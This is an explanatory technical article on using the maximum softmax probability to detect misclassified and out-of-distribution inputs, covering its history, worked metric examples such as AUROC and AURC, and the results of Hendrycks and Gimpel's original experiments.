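# Softmax confidence as a baseline for detecting misclassified and out-of-distribution inputs

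## What goes wrong when a classifier meets a hard or unfamiliar input?

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the probability that a neural network classifier assigns to the class it predicts. When the MSP is low, the prediction is more often wrong, and the input is more often unlike the training data. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed it as a baseline for detecting both problems. This detector uses only the probabilities that a trained classifier already computes, and papers on new detectors still compare against it a decade later.

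An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. Most classifiers are designed as if every test input will be ID, which *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) calls the closed-set assumption. In practice, classifiers also receive OOD inputs, including some that belong to none of the classes.

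### From image to probability

A classifier trained on labelled photographs of cats and dogs takes a grid of pixel values as input. Successive layers turn the pixels into a shorter list of numbers, called hidden features, and training adjusts the layers until cats and dogs tend to produce different features. The last layer computes a weighted sum of the features for each class. This raw score is the class's logit, and it can be any real number.

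The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, which makes every value positive, and divides each result by their total, so that the probabilities add to one. With a cat logit a and a dog logit b,

p(cat) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)),

and with n classes the probability of class i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)).

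The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is the MSP. If a photograph yields a cat logit of 3 and a dog logit of 1, the exponentials are about 20.1 and 2.7, so the prediction is "cat" with an MSP of 88%. If the cat logit rises to 5, the MSP becomes 98%. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute many overconfident predictions to the exponential's rapid growth. Small additions to the logits change the probabilities substantially, and an even split between the classes is uncommon even for OOD inputs.

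Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits and keeps only the differences between them. Logits of 5 and 1 give the same 98% as logits of −5 and −9. An image that scores low as a cat and even lower as a dog can therefore get the same MSP as a clear photo of a cat.

### A misread cat, a blurred cat and an airplane

Suppose the classifier labels a clear photograph of a long-haired cat "dog". This is a misclassification because the input is ID and the right label was available. A better classifier might have chosen it. But nobody could reliably label some misclassified inputs. Garris and Wilson (1992), in *Reject Mechanisms for Massively Parallel Neural Network Character Recognition Systems*, studied hand-printed forms at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and found digits so malformed that a 3 looks like an 8 to a human reader.

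A blurred photograph of a cat is an example of covariate shift, in which the inputs change but their correct labels are still among the classes the model was trained on. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) defines it as a change in p(x), the distribution of inputs, while p(y|x), the probability of each label given an input, stays the same. Its examples include blurred images from a faulty camera, more fog than the designers anticipated, and a vision model trained on daytime pictures and used at night.

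A classifier may still label a blurred photo of a cat correctly, and its users usually want it to. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) write in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* that most models should generalize to inputs with covariate shift, such as blur, so a detector that rejected every blurred cat photo would discard correct predictions. They make an exception for high-risk tasks such as medical image classification, where a designer may want predictions only for inputs that match the training distribution exactly.

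An airplane shown to a classifier of cats and dogs is a case of semantic shift, because it belongs to a class the classifier never trained on. Both available labels are wrong, and more training on cats and dogs won't make either one right. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model should make no prediction here, and they describe detecting semantic shift as the mainstream of OOD detection. Their example is a food classifier that receives a selfie. Hodge and colleagues give a more worrying example, a car developed for the European market that encounters a Chinese traffic sign.

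These three cases differ in the correct label, which a detector does not have. They also overlap in practice. Yang and colleagues point out that a change in the classes always changes the inputs too, so the airplane is both a new class and an unusual array of pixels. A score that responds to unusual pixels will also flag the blurred cat, even when the classifier has labelled it correctly. If the score instead measures the classifier's doubt between "cat" and "dog", it will flag the ambiguous cat, but it will flag the airplane only if the classifier happens to be unsure about that image too.

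### Near and far

Unfamiliar classes differ in how closely they resemble the trained ones. For the cat-and-dog classifier, a fox is near OOD and a handwritten digit is far OOD. Benchmarks usually assign whole datasets to the near or far group. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a standard test suite, includes classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes that include cats, birds and cars. For these classifiers, the near group contains photographs of other objects, such as bottles and apples, and the far group contains digits, textures and scenes. The far images differ from the training data in both meaning and low-level image statistics, which makes them easier to detect.

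Definitions of near and far OOD differ slightly. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the suite, defines near-OOD data as having only semantic shift, and far-OOD data as also having an obvious covariate shift. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) uses the similarity of both labels and style. An airplane photographed in the same style as the cats is near OOD under the 2022 definition because only the class has changed, but it might not be under the 2025 definition because most people wouldn't consider the two labels similar.

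The distinction between near and far out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs is even harder to draw on ImageNet, because almost any new object resembles one of its 1,000 varied classes. According to *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), ImageNet's near and far groups reflect detection difficulty more than similarity in meaning. Detectors do worse on near OOD inputs in both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but while this is a real finding on CIFAR-10, on ImageNet it follows partly from how the groups are defined.

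Which group matters more depends on the application. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) argues that near-OOD classes are more relevant to safety-critical systems, and that distinguishing images of cats and cars from images of bedrooms and towers is a poor test of practical conditions. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* adds a harder case, which it calls adjacent OOD, where the unfamiliar input shares nearly all its features with the training data. For example, a facial expression classifier may receive an image of someone from its training data making an expression it wasn't trained on.

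### Silent failure

A softmax classifier labels every input as one of its trained classes, even when none of them fits, whereas much ordinary software returns an error for a file it cannot process. The classifier's probabilities sum to one over those classes, which leaves no probability for "none of these". With n classes, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is therefore at least 1/n, and it equals 1/n only when all the logits are equal. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs must label an airplane as one or the other with an MSP of at least 50%, and any difference between the two logits raises the MSP above 50%.

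Hendrycks and Gimpel say such classifiers fail silently, because they make wrong predictions with high confidence and nothing in the output marks them as errors. In their experiment, a classifier of handwritten digits had a mean maximum softmax probability (MSP) of 91% on random noise.

Garris and Wilson had documented this forced choice in a working system long before. Their software cut a "5" and a "6" out of a form as a single image, and the digit classifier read the pair as a "7", so the record had one wrong digit in place of two correct ones. They stress that such errors cascade because every later component treats the classifier's output as correct.

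Errors can do more harm when a machine acts on the label. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda by Dario Amodei and colleagues, describes a medical classifier so confident in a wrong diagnosis that nobody reviews it, and an autonomous agent that overloads a power grid because it wrongly infers a shortage. Safety checks can fail too. If a robot relies on a trained vision system to confirm that its route is clear, that check can fail on the same unfamiliar scene as the rest of the robot. These cases are hypothetical, but the agenda also reports that speech recognisers at the time were usually overconfident in their wrong transcriptions of noisy or accented speech.

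A classifier is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match its observed accuracy, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration concerns only in-distribution (ID) data, as Yang and colleagues note. A classifier can therefore be well calibrated on cats and dogs and still label an airplane as one of them with 98% confidence.

A detector adds a score and a threshold to the classifier's label. When the score falls on the wrong side of the threshold, the system can pass the input to a person, as a driving system might hand control back to the driver. It can also abstain, which is called selective classification. In a machine that has to keep moving, the score may raise an alarm or trigger what Hodge and colleagues call a safe fallback mechanism. These responses all have drawbacks. Garris and Wilson observe that rejecting more characters improves accuracy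 on the accepted ones but sends more to human typists, whose work automatic reading is meant to reduce.

### Before 2016

Yang and colleagues date the term "OOD detection" to 2017, but the problem is older. The idea of letting a classifier decline to answer goes back to machines that read printed characters. In *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, Chow (1957) assigned separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, so that a designer could specify how many rejections to accept to avoid one error. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) described an optimum rejection rule and a general relation between the error rate and the reject rate.

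Chow's rule rejects a character when the probability of its most likely class falls below a threshold. The MSP detector uses essentially the same rule, which is optimal only if the probabilities are the true ones. Dalitz points out in *kNN Confidence and Rejection* that Chow also assumed the designer knows all the classes beforehand. The rule therefore addresses ambiguity between known classes, such as a cat that might be a dog, but not inputs from unknown classes, such as an airplane.

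Researchers later applied the same method to neural networks. Garris and Wilson compared two ways of rejecting doubtful characters: a fixed threshold on the output of the winning class, and a second neural network that took all the classifier's outputs and learned when to reject. They expected the second network to be more accurate, but it was not. They reasoned that the classifier's strongly non-linear output had removed most of the relation between accuracy and every output except the winner's. They suggested that a better reject mechanism would need information that had not passed through the classifier's final function.

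Speech recognition faced unfamiliar inputs more directly, because speakers use words missing from a recogniser's dictionary. In *Confidence Measures for Hybrid HMM/ANN Speech Recognition* (1997), Williams and Renals identified such words and unclear sound as major sources of error. These correspond roughly to semantic and covariate shift, respectively. Their recogniser used a neural network to estimate the probability of each speech sound at each moment. From those probabilities they computed several confidence scores, including the average log probability of the recognised sound and the entropy of the whole distribution, which measures how evenly the probability is spread.

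They tested the scores on equal numbers of right and wrong recognitions, so accepting everything would give an error of 0.50. For single sounds, the average log probability did best, with an error of 0.22 in one setting and 0.26 in another. For whole words, the best score had an error of 0.27. It counted competing hypotheses and used the language model as well as the network. The network's own probabilities therefore helped detect its mistakes, but many went undetected.

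Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) made those probabilities look much less trustworthy in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. They evolved images by random mutation and kept any that raised a network's probability for some class. Within 50 generations, a digit classifier gave at least 99.99% to images that looked nothing like digits. A classifier trained on ImageNet was harder to fool when the mutations changed pixels one by one, and its median confidence reached only about 22% after 20,000 generations. The median rose to 88% when the procedure generated regular patterns instead.

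"Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled" also tested whether retraining the networks with an extra class for "fooling images" would fix the problem. Fifteen rounds of retraining did not help the digit classifier, because an evolutionary algorithm kept producing new images that scored 99.99% confidence. For the ImageNet classifier, one round cut the median confidence on new fooling images from 88% to 12%.

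Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this happens because such a classifier learns p(y|x), which divides the whole space of possible images into class regions. Most of each region lies far from any training image, so an image deep inside the cat region can get a high probability without looking like a cat. A model that also estimated p(x) could in principle mark the image as improbable, though they noted that the generative models of the time did not scale to ImageNet. Their images are a worst case, because the search selected them for high confidence. The experiment shows that meaningless images classified with high confidence are easy to find, but not how often a classifier would encounter them by chance.

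*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned these worries into a research goal. A system should often perform well on a new distribution, and it should be able to tell when it is performing badly so that it can act conservatively or ask a person. In time-critical situations, though, there may be no time to ask. Many of the remedies the paper reviewed needed strong assumptions about how the world had changed. Several assumed that p(y|x) stays fixed, which nobody can check without labels for the new data. Hendrycks and Gimpel cited the paper the same year and tested how well the MSP alone could detect when a classifier was likely to be wrong.

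## How does the maximum softmax probability detector work, and how is it scored?

The detector works in four steps:

1. Run the input through the trained classifier to get one logit per class.
2. Apply the softmax function to turn the logits into probabilities.
3. Take the largest probability. This is the MSP, and its class is the prediction.
4. Accept the prediction if the MSP is at or above a threshold chosen beforehand. Otherwise reject it.

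Suppose a classifier of cats, dogs and rabbits computes logits of 4, 1 and 0 for one photograph. The exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3, so the prediction is "cat" with an MSP of 54.6/58.3 = 0.936. A second photograph produces logits of 2, 1.5 and 1, which give an MSP of 0.506. The classifier labels both photographs "cat", but with a threshold of 0.60 the detector accepts the first label and rejects the second.

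A rejection doesn't show what is wrong. The second photograph could be of a cat that looks like a dog, or of a fox. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured separately how well the detector catches each kind of problem.

### Choosing the threshold

Some metrics summarise a detector's performance over all thresholds, but anyone who uses a detector has to pick a single threshold. A common choice is the one that accepts 95% of ID inputs.

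To find the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, a designer runs the classifier on, say, 1,000 ID images held out from training and sorts their MSPs from lowest to highest. If there are no ties, the 51st value is the threshold, because 50 images fall below it and 950 are at or above it. The images have to be held out because classifiers tend to be more confident on their own training data. A threshold taken from training images would be too high and would reject more than 5% of new ones.

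This procedure needs no labels or OOD data, because the share of ID inputs that the detector accepts depends only on their MSPs. Not needing OOD data is convenient because a designer seldom knows which unfamiliar inputs will turn up. However, a threshold chosen this way doesn't guarantee that the detector will reject any particular share of OOD inputs.

The share of out-of-distribution images that a detector misses can vary a lot between datasets. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) tested ODIN, a later detector built on the MSP, with a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. With the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, ODIN missed 4.3% of the images from TinyImageNet (small object photographs), 11.4% of those from LSUN (scenes) and 50.9% of those from SVHN (house-number digits).

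They also tried a threshold tuned on CIFAR-100 as a stand-in for unfamiliar data. This lowered the miss rate on the house numbers to 17.0%, but the detector now rejected 19.6% of the CIFAR-10 images. They consider both ways of setting a threshold legitimate, provided that the same threshold is used for every OOD dataset and is chosen without any of the final test data.

For misclassification detection, a designer may prefer to limit the error rate, for example by allowing at most 5% errors among accepted predictions. This requires labelled ID data to identify which held-out predictions are wrong. The probabilities don't need to be calibrated, as Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. A threshold of 0.97 works as well as one of 0.60 if it separates the predictions in the right place.

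Jaeger and colleagues tested an existing algorithm that picks the threshold with the highest coverage (the share of inputs accepted) while keeping the chance of exceeding a chosen error rate below a set limit. They applied it to a learned confidence score on CIFAR-100 with a target error rate of 15%. On new ID images, the error rate exceeded the target negligibly, if at all. When they corrupted the images, the guarantee began to fail. Any threshold fixed on ID data has this weakness, because the held-out images don't show how often the model errs on other kinds of input.

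### Entropy and other close variants

The MSP ignores how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes. Entropy takes it into account:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₙ log pₙ).

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log n, when all n classes are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the predictions for the two photographs above have entropies of 0.27 and 1.02, out of a maximum of 1.10 for three classes. High entropy is a sign that an input may be misclassified or out-of-distribution.

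Another option is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution, which measures how far the probabilities are from an even split. It equals log n − H, where n is the number of classes and H is the entropy, so for a fixed n it ranks inputs in the same order as negative entropy. Hendrycks and Gimpel report in a footnote that its AUROC and AUPR values were highly correlated with those of the MSP.

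The MSP and entropy always rank inputs identically when there are two classes, but they can rank them differently when there are three. For example, probabilities of 0.55, 0.225 and 0.225 have a higher MSP than 0.50, 0.50 and 0, but also a higher entropy (1.00 against 0.69). The first prediction is therefore safer according to the MSP but riskier according to entropy.

Such cases seem to matter little in practice. Jaeger and colleagues scored both measures on a vision transformer, a large image classifier, using ID test images from six datasets. The two measures gave the same results, to the precision reported, on five datasets and very close results on the sixth.

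*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024) lists two more scores computed from the same probabilities. The softmax margin is the gap between the two largest probabilities, which is 0.89 for the first photograph and 0.20 for the second. The negative Gini score uses the sum of the squared probabilities.

### AUROC: how often is the order right?

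The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. With the MSP as the score, this is the probability that a random correct prediction has a higher MSP than a random wrong one for misclassification detection, or that a random ID input has a higher MSP than a random OOD input for OOD detection.

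For example, a classifier might make six predictions, four correct with MSPs of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and two wrong with MSPs of 0.80 and 0.55. This gives 4 × 2 = 8 pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction. The correct prediction has the higher MSP in every pair except 0.60 against 0.80, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 87.5%. A tie would count as half a pair, and random scores would give an AUROC of 50% on average.

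The name refers to the area under a curve that plots the fraction of correct predictions accepted (the true positive rate) against the fraction of wrong predictions accepted (the false positive rate) as the threshold falls. At a threshold of 0.85, the detector accepts three of the four correct predictions and neither wrong one. At 0.60, it accepts all four correct predictions and one of the two wrong ones. The area under the full curve is the same 7/8. Swapping which group counts as positive doesn't change the area, as long as the sign of the score changes too.

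AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure the distance between them. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues simulated several detectors with an AUROC of 100%. In one, a wide gap separated the ID scores from the OOD scores, so almost any threshold in the gap would work. In another, the two groups of scores nearly touched, so a small mistake in the threshold would cause many errors.

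They proposed a metric that averages the two error rates over every threshold from 0 to 1, where lower is better. These two detectors scored 5% and 43%. They acknowledge that this metric has its own problem, which is that rescaling the scores changes it even when the scores stay in the same order and the detector can still make exactly the same decisions.

AUROC also does not measure how often the classifier is right. Suppose retraining the classifier in the six-prediction example leaves the MSPs unchanged but makes the prediction at 0.60 wrong. Accuracy drops from 67% to 50%, but AUROC rises from 87.5% to 100% because every remaining correct prediction (0.99, 0.95 and 0.90) now scores above every wrong one (0.80, 0.60 and 0.55).

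This matters for any method that changes how the classifier is trained. Jaeger and colleagues explain that such a method changes which predictions are wrong, and so changes the test set it is scored on. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019) argue that AUROC and AUPR comparisons are fair only between scores computed from the same classifier, and that comparing across classifiers encourages researchers to give up accuracy. Comparing the MSP with entropy on one trained network avoids the problem because both scores are evaluated on the same mistakes.

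In OOD detection, the usual AUROC is calculated as if the detector should accept every ID input, even those the classifier gets wrong. If the classifier labels a cat as a dog and the detector rejects that label, the rejection counts against the detector. Jaeger and colleagues recommend excluding misclassified ID inputs from the test when the purpose is to measure how well a detector finds new classes.

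### FPR95: how many unfamiliar inputs get through?

FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. Suppose 950 of 1,000 ID images and 80 of 200 OOD images have an MSP of at least 0.60. The threshold is then 0.60, and the FPR95 is 80/200, or 40%.

FPR95 is easier to relate to a working system than AUROC, but it describes performance at only one threshold, the one that accepts 95% of ID inputs. A detector with a better FPR95 than another may be worse for a designer who wants to accept 99% of ID inputs, or who can tolerate rejecting 20% of them.

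Papers also define FPR95 differently. The definition above treats ID inputs as the positive class, but Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that other papers treat OOD inputs as positive, and a few don't specify. When OOD inputs are positive, FPR95 is the share of ID inputs the detector rejects at the threshold where it catches 95% of OOD inputs. For one of their simulated detectors, FPR95 was 80% with ID inputs as positive and 46% with OOD inputs as positive. Treating OOD inputs as positive also requires a new threshold for each OOD dataset, which a deployed system couldn't have.

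### AUPR: how many alarms are genuine?

AUROC and FPR95 don't depend on how common errors or OOD inputs are, but the share of false alarms an operator has to deal with does. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 inputs are OOD, and the detector has the 40% FPR95 above. It catches 60 of the OOD inputs but also rejects 5% of the 9,900 ID inputs, which is 495. Only 60 of the 555 alarms, or 11%, are caused by an OOD input.

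Precision is the share of alarms that are genuine, and recall is the share of positive examples that the detector catches. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) summarises precision over all levels of recall. Researchers usually calculate it as average precision, which is the mean of the precision values at the thresholds where the detector first catches each positive example.

In the six-prediction example, when the wrong predictions are the positive class, the detector flags predictions from the lowest MSP upwards. The first one flagged, at 0.55, is an error, so the precision is 1. To reach the other error, at 0.80, the detector also has to flag the correct prediction at 0.60, which makes the precision 2/3. The AUPR is the average of these two precisions, 83%. If the correct predictions are the positive class instead, the AUPR is 95%.

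The chance level also depends on which class counts as positive. A detector that scores inputs at random has precision roughly equal to the share of positive examples, which is 33% for errors here and 67% for correct predictions. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore report AUPR both ways and print the chance level beside each value.

Replacing each correct prediction with ten copies of itself shows the effect of the base rate. There are now 40 correct predictions and two errors. The AUROC is still 7/8, because the proportion of correctly ordered pairs hasn't changed. But to flag the error at 0.80, the detector must now also flag ten correct predictions at 0.60, so the precision there falls from 2/3 to 2/12. The AUPR for errors drops from 83% to 58%, although the detector scores each input as before. AUPR values from test sets with different error rates are therefore not directly comparable.

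AUPR can also make a bad classifier look good. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that a classifier that is always wrong gets a perfect AUPR when errors are the positive class, since every prediction the detector flags is an error. They advise researchers to report accuracy alongside AUPR. According to Jaeger and colleagues, this version of AUPR is typically highest at the start of training, when the classifier still makes many mistakes.

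### AURC: what error rate remains after rejection?

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) combines the quality of the ranking with the accuracy of the classifier. Here "risk" means the error rate among accepted predictions. To compute it, accept the prediction with the highest MSP, then the top two, and so on, and record the error rate each time. For the original six predictions:

| Lowest MSP accepted | Prediction added | Accepted | Wrong | Error rate |
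|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | correct | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | correct | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.90 | correct | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.80 | wrong | 4 | 1 | 0.250 |
| 0.60 | correct | 5 | 1 | 0.200 |
| 0.55 | wrong | 6 | 2 | 0.333 |

The average of the last column, 0.131, is the AURC, and lower is better. For the retrained classifier that got a third image wrong, the last three error rates are 1/4, 2/5 and 3/6, and the AURC rises to 0.192. AURC therefore correctly ranks the retrained classifier as worse, even though its AUROC is perfect. For this reason, Jaeger and colleagues recommend AURC as the main metric for failure detection, and they use it in their large comparison of confidence scores.

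The exact AURC value depends on the implementation. The plain average above follows the formula that Zhou and colleagues describe as the widely used one. Jaeger and colleagues join the points with straight lines and measure the area underneath, which gives about 0.103 for the same six predictions. The gap is large here because the example is tiny, but comparing AURC values from different programs still requires care. Zhou and colleagues add that an AURC computed from a limited sample is generally a biased estimate of the population value, though the bias vanishes as the sample grows.

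They also show that AURC is a weighted error rate in which more confident errors count more. In a large population, an error with higher confidence than a fraction G of all predictions gets a weight of −ln(1 − G). The average weight is 1. The weight is 0.69 for an error in the middle of the ranking, 2.3 at the 90th percentile, and 4.6 at the 99th. Confident errors get more weight because they remain among the accepted predictions at nearly every threshold, and at strict thresholds few other predictions remain.

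Traub, Bungert and colleagues (*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, 2024) think this weighting is excessive. If six predictions are ranked from most to least confident, for example, and the two errors come first and last, the AUROC is 50% and the AURC is 0.436. If the errors come third and fourth instead, accuracy and AUROC stay the same, but the AURC improves to 0.261. Traub and colleagues constructed a case in which AURC improves even though accuracy and AUROC both get worse.

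The same thing happened with two real confidence scores on CIFAR-10. One came with higher accuracy and a better ranking but had the worse AURC because of a few very confident errors. Four of its 446 errors caused the first four peaks in its risk curve. The images behind these confident errors were ambiguous or mislabeled, so AURC partly measured the quality of the labels.

Their alternative, the area under the generalised risk coverage curve (AUGRC), divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all inputs instead of the number of accepted ones. For right-or-wrong errors it follows directly from accuracy and AUROC:

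AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ (1 − accuracy)².

The original six predictions have an AUGRC of 0.083, and the retrained classifier's predictions have an AUGRC of 0.125. AUGRC always improves when either accuracy or AUROC improves and the other stays fixed. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed which of 13 confidence scores ranked in the top three on five of the six datasets that Traub and colleagues tested.

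The choice between them depends on the use. If a system will accept only its most confident predictions, a mistake near the top of the ranking is serious, and a heavy weight makes sense. But most systems are meant to accept the majority of their inputs. Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2023), in *Empirical Optimal Risk to Quantify Model Trustworthiness for Failure Detection*, object that AURC averages over very low levels of coverage, which have little practical interest. AURC also doesn't tell a designer which threshold to use.

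Ao and colleagues instead measured only the part of the curve where coverage is at least the classifier's accuracy. A perfect ranking would have no errors below that point. On ImageNet, a vision transformer had a much lower, and so better, AURC than ConvNext (0.040 against 0.057). On the restricted part of the curve, after subtracting the unavoidable errors, ConvNext did very slightly better (0.00638 against 0.00645). Most of the difference in AURC therefore came from thresholds that reject more inputs than either network gets wrong.

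Some papers try to remove the effect of accuracy by reporting excess AURC (E-AURC), which is the AURC minus the value a perfect ranking would have with the same number of errors. For the six predictions, a perfect ranking gives 0.089, which leaves an excess of 0.042. The subtraction removes only part of the effect. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, describe two models that rank their predictions equally well but differ in accuracy. Their AURCs are 0.8 and 0.2, and a perfect ranking would give 0.482 and 0.022. The more accurate model still has the lower excess, 0.178 against 0.318.

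### When different probabilities round to 1

All these metrics depend on the order of the scores, which can be lost to rounding when a computer calculates the softmax. In exact arithmetic, the MSP is always below 1 because every other class has some probability. But computers store numbers with limited precision, so different MSPs that are close enough to 1 all become exactly 1 and can no longer be ranked.

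With two classes and the common 32-bit format, the MSP rounds to 1 once the larger logit leads by about 17. If the lead is 18 for a wrong prediction and 30 for a correct one, the exact MSPs are below 1 by about 0.000000015 and 0.0000000000001. The correct prediction should rank higher, but both MSPs are stored as 1, so the detector can't separate them.

Jaeger and colleagues noticed the problem when they tried to save disk space by storing logits in a 16-bit format, and the MSP's results became much worse. They went back to 32 bits, the default, and found that many probabilities were still rounding to 1. These are their results for a vision transformer on CIFAR-10:

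| Precision | Cases with rounding errors | AUROC for errors | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 92.2% | 69.3% | 0.0076 |
| 32-bit | 81.8% | 85.9% | 0.0035 |
| 64-bit | 1.9% | 94.9% | 0.0010 |

The classifier makes the same predictions in all three rows, with an accuracy of 98.8%. The 9-point difference in AUROC between 32 and 64 bits comes entirely from numerical precision, and it is large enough to make a new detector look better than the MSP when it isn't.

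Rounding harmed the vision transformer's results more than those of the older convolutional networks in the study because its predictions were more confident. On CIFAR-10, only 1.5% of the convolutional network's cases had rounding errors at 32 bits, and its AUROC was 93.7% at both 32 and 64 bits. Rounding also does no harm when all the tied predictions are correct. On SVHN, 17% of the convolutional network's cases had rounding errors at 32 bits, but this lowered its AUROC by less than 0.1 points.

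Ties in confidence can also cause errors in the scoring code. Jaeger and colleagues found that an earlier AURC program treated tied predictions as if they had a definite order, which added random noise to the result. Their version moves to a new point on the curve only when the confidence changes.

To avoid the rounding, they recommend converting the logits to 64-bit numbers before applying the softmax. The alternative is temperature scaling, which first divides all the logits by a constant to keep the largest probabilities further from 1.

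## What did the original experiments test and find?

Hendrycks and Gimpel first released their paper in October 2016 and published the final version at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2017. They tested whether the MSP could detect misclassified and OOD inputs in images and text, and OOD inputs in speech. They used several kinds of data because results on images alone might not carry over to other data and networks.

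### Detecting errors

Three of the classifiers labelled images. A small three-layer network read the handwritten digits of MNIST. One deep convolutional network classified photographs from CIFAR-10, and another classified similar photographs from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The text classifiers were mostly simpler. A linear classifier averaged the word vectors (lists of numbers that represent words) for each IMDB movie review and predicted whether the review was positive. Others predicted the topic of newsgroup posts and Reuters news stories, or tagged each word in *Wall Street Journal* articles and tweets with its part of speech.

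| Test data | Test error | AUROC | AUPR for errors (chance) | Mean MSP of wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.69% | 97% | 48% (1.7%) | 86% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.96% | 93% | 43% (5%) | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 87% | 62% (21%) | 66% |
| IMDB reviews | 11.9% | 82% | 36% (12%) | 74% |
| Newsgroups, 15 topics | 7.31% | 89% | 42% (7.3%) | 53% |
| Reuters, 6 topics | 2.53% | 89% | 35% (2.5%) | 77% |
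| Reuters, 40 topics | 7.55% | 91% | 45% (7.6%) | 62% |
| *Wall Street Journal* tags | 3.68% | 96% | 51% (3.7%) | 71% |
| Twitter tags | 12.59% | 89% | 53% (13%) | 69% |

On MNIST, the wrong predictions had a mean MSP of 86%, but the AUROC was still 97% because the right predictions had even higher MSPs. In one run of the authors' code for the digit experiment, shown in notebook.community's *MNIST Softmax Stats*, the mean MSP was 99.8% for right predictions and 84.8% for wrong ones. Someone who read 85% as the chance of being right would trust a typical error, but 85% is a warning when correct digits usually score above 99%.

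The AUPR for detecting errors on MNIST is 48%, which is far above its chance level but means that about half the alarms are false, averaged over all levels of recall. The AUPR is higher on CIFAR-100 partly because the chance level is higher there.

Hendrycks and Gimpel note that detection gets worse on the image datasets as the classifier's error rate rises. The image AUROCs follow this pattern, but the text results don't. The IMDB classifier makes fewer mistakes than the CIFAR-100 classifier, yet its MSP is worse at detecting them. The six-topic Reuters classifier is wrong 2.53% of the time, but its AUROC is no better than that of the tweet tagger, which is wrong five times as often. So a classifier's accuracy is a poor guide to how well its MSP will separate errors from correct predictions.

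### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

To test out-of-distribution detection, the authors used inputs from other datasets, random noise, and topics left out of training. The other datasets included SUN (photographs of scenes), Omniglot (handwritten characters from many alphabets), and notMNIST (printed characters in various typefaces).

| Trained on | Unfamiliar inputs | AUROC | Mean MSP of unfamiliar inputs |
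|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SUN scenes | 95% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 97% | 77% |
| CIFAR-100 | SUN scenes | 91% | 56% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 88% | 77% |
| MNIST | Omniglot | 96% | 86% |
| MNIST | notMNIST | 85% | 92% |
| MNIST | CIFAR-10 in black and white | 95% | 87% |
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 90% | 91% |
| MNIST | Uniform noise | 99% | 83% |
| IMDB reviews | Product reviews | 95% | 62% |
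| IMDB reviews | Professional movie reviews | 94% | 63% |
| Newsgroups, 15 topics | 5 other topics | 75% | 65% |
| Reuters, 6 topics | 2 other topics | 92% | 72% |
| Reuters, 40 topics | 12 other topics | 95% | 47% |
| *Wall Street Journal* | Tweets | 80% | 81% |
| *Wall Street Journal* | Weblogs | 61% | 93% |

The mean MSP of unfamiliar inputs is a poor guide by itself to how well they can be detected, because detection depends on how their MSPs compare with the network's usual confidence on its own test images. Gaussian noise had a mean MSP of 77% on both CIFAR networks, but the AUROC was 97% on CIFAR-10 and 88% on CIFAR-100. The usual confidence is probably lower on CIFAR-100 because that network has 100 classes.

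On MNIST, printed characters were harder to detect than photographs, probably because they share more strokes and shapes with digits. Omniglot characters are handwritten like the digits, and the AUROC was still 96%, but the authors had removed some of the hardest cases. Their code uses only 15 of the alphabets because, according to a comment, the others have characters that look like digits.

Random noise was not always easy to detect either. The MNIST network was more confident on Gaussian noise than on photographs, and the AUROC was lower. Uniform noise, whose values all lie between 0 and 1, was much easier to detect. In a code comment, the authors warn that the detector would fail on Gaussian noise with 100 times the spread, though they considered such inputs unrealistic.

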